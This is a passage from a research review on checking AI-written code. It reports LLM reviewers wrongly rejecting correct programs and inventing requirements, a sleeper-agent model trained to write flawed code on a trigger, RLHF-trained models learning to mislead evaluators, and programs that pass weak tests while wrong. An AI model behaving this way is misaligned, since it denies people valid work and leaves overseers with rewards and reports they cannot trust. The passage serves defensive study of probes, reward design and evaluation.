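An earlier generation of AI reviewers often rejected correct programs. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked models to compare short programs with written requirements, without running the code. GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct solutions to HumanEval exercises, and 73.2% when the instructions also asked it to explain its verdict and fix the code. The same change reduced the share of faulty programs it accepted from 2.4% to zero, so the longer instructions mostly made it more likely to reject any program.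 Across the five models in the study, nearly half of the explanations for rejecting correct code cited a supposed error in the program's logic, and another 14% added a requirement that the task didn't contain.

These studies differ in more than the age of the reviewers, so they don't show that newer reviewers have simply become too lenient. Jin and Chen's faulty programs contained deliberately inserted bugs, whereas every wrong patch in the Claude experiment had already passed a set of tests, which removes many of the easy ones. The Claude models could also run code, and they were told not to reject a patch over style or speed. Any team that uses an AI reviewer should measure both kinds of error on its own code, because a small change in the instructions can replace one kind with the other.

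A reviewer's complaint is much more useful if it includes an input that makes the program fail, because someone can then run the program on that input and check the complaint. Jin and Chen propose a similar method in which the reviewer suggests a fix and a computer tests both the original and the fixed version. Without such a check, using the reviewer's verdict as a training reward would replace a human evaluator's blind spots with the reviewer's, and training could favour programs that exploit them.

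### Looking inside the model

A language model computes many numbers, called activations, as it processes text. A probe is a simple classifier that uses these numbers to predict something about the text, such as whether a program is wrong. It needs no tests and would work even on a fault nobody has thought to look for, provided the activations contain a sign of it.

Wen and colleagues tried a probing method that other researchers had used on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write flawed code when a certain trigger appears in its instructions. The original method takes the difference between the model's activations for the answers "yes" and "no" to a question such as "Are you a helpful AI?" This difference gives a direction, and the probe scores a program by how far the model's activations for that program point in that direction. Wen and colleagues replaced this calculation with a small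 neural network and tried many settings to improve the results.

The original probe had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 99.3% on the sleeper agent. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen wrong program a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct one, so random guessing scores 50%. On the models that Wen and colleagues had trained with RLHF, even the best settings did little better than 50%.

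This is good evidence that a probe that works on a deliberately backdoored model won't necessarily work on one that learned to mislead people as a side effect of training. The sleeper agent writes flawed code when it detects the trigger, so a probe could do well by recognising the trigger's effect on the activations, without any information about whether the code works. The model trained on two easy tests had no trigger. If it wrote wrong programs because it was only partly competent, it may have had no hidden bad mode for the probe to find.

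Despite this result, the model's activations may have contained information about correctness. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro and Devanbu, 2025) compared the activations for correct and incorrect programs written for the same tasks. In four models, the resulting signal identified correct code better than the models' stated confidence did.

The signal is fragile, however. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tried 576 combinations of models, data and extraction methods, and no method was best throughout. When they built the probe with examples from the same benchmark, one method picked the correct program from four candidates 71% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. Its accuracy fell to between 16% and 28%, compared with 25% for guessing, when they built the probe with a separate set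 of simple, machine-written tasks.

The models in these studies have seven or eight billion parameters, about the same as Wen and colleagues' code model. A fairer test would build a probe from the trained model's own programs, both correct ones and wrong ones that pass the two easy tests, and then try it on new problems. If that probe also failed, it would be stronger evidence that the model's activations don't distinguish these wrong programs from correct ones, but researchers would still need to rule out a poor choice of probe.

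### Changing the reward

Besides using the methods above to check finished programs, a developer can make wrong programs less rewarding during training. Wen and colleagues' control model, which was trained on all the tests, misled evaluators much less often. However, running every test on every program takes more computing time, and someone has to write the tests first.

Another option, which takes less compute, is to keep running two tests per program but choose them at random each time. Suppose a wrong program passes 31 of a problem's 34 tests, including the two easiest. It would pass two random tests only 83% of the time, so its average reward would fall from 1 to 0.83 and training could favor a correct program. A program that passes only about a quarter of the tests, like the trained model's program for counting words, would earn full reward about 7% of the time.

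The difference is smaller for rare faults. A program that fails only one of the 34 tests would still pass two random ones 94% of the time, so it would take many samples to tell it apart from a correct program. A fault that none of the 34 tests covers would not be penalized.

#### Keeping some tests out of training

Developers can also use some tests for the reward and hold others back. If the share of rewarded programs that fail the held-back tests rises during training, that is a sign that the reward is becoming less reliable. Zhang measured a similar share in an experiment with short Python exercises, and it stayed at about 15%.

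Holding back tests weakens the reward. If a developer sets aside 10 of 34 tests at random, a wrong program that fails three of the 34 has only a 2% chance of earning full reward, because all three would have to be among the held-back tests. A program that fails one test has a 29% chance. The held-back tests also become less informative if the developer repeatedly uses them to choose which version of a model to keep, because this also selects for programs that pass them.

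Skilled people need time to make good tests, whether the developer uses the tests for the reward or holds them back. According to Rajan, the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark for coding agents, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks, or about 50 minutes per task. Rajan then attacked the repaired benchmark and still found wrong patches that passed the tests on 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

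#### Giving evaluators more time

The ten-minute limit probably constrained Wen and colleagues' evaluators, who took more than nine minutes on average. Kaufman and colleagues' participants also took longer when they correctly spotted an incorrect assertion (123 seconds on average) than when they wrongly accepted one (97 seconds). But the extra time may not be why they found the mistake. In a follow-up, ten programmers who thought aloud mostly looked for a counterexample after they had begun to suspect that something was wrong. A person who doesn't suspect the coin program could spend an hour testing it with American coins and still miss its mistake.

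Giving evaluators more time to check each program quickly increases the total work. At ten minutes each, 8,525 verdicts on programs, as many as Wen and colleagues had for one question-answering experiment, would take about 1,400 hours. At an hour each, they would take 8,525 hours, or more than four years of full-time work for one person.

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between many quick verdicts and fewer careful ones. More quick verdicts help average out random mistakes, but not mistakes that most evaluators share. If most of them overlook unusual sets of coins, the developer would probably do better to buy fewer verdicts and spend the savings on finding the inputs that evaluators should look at.
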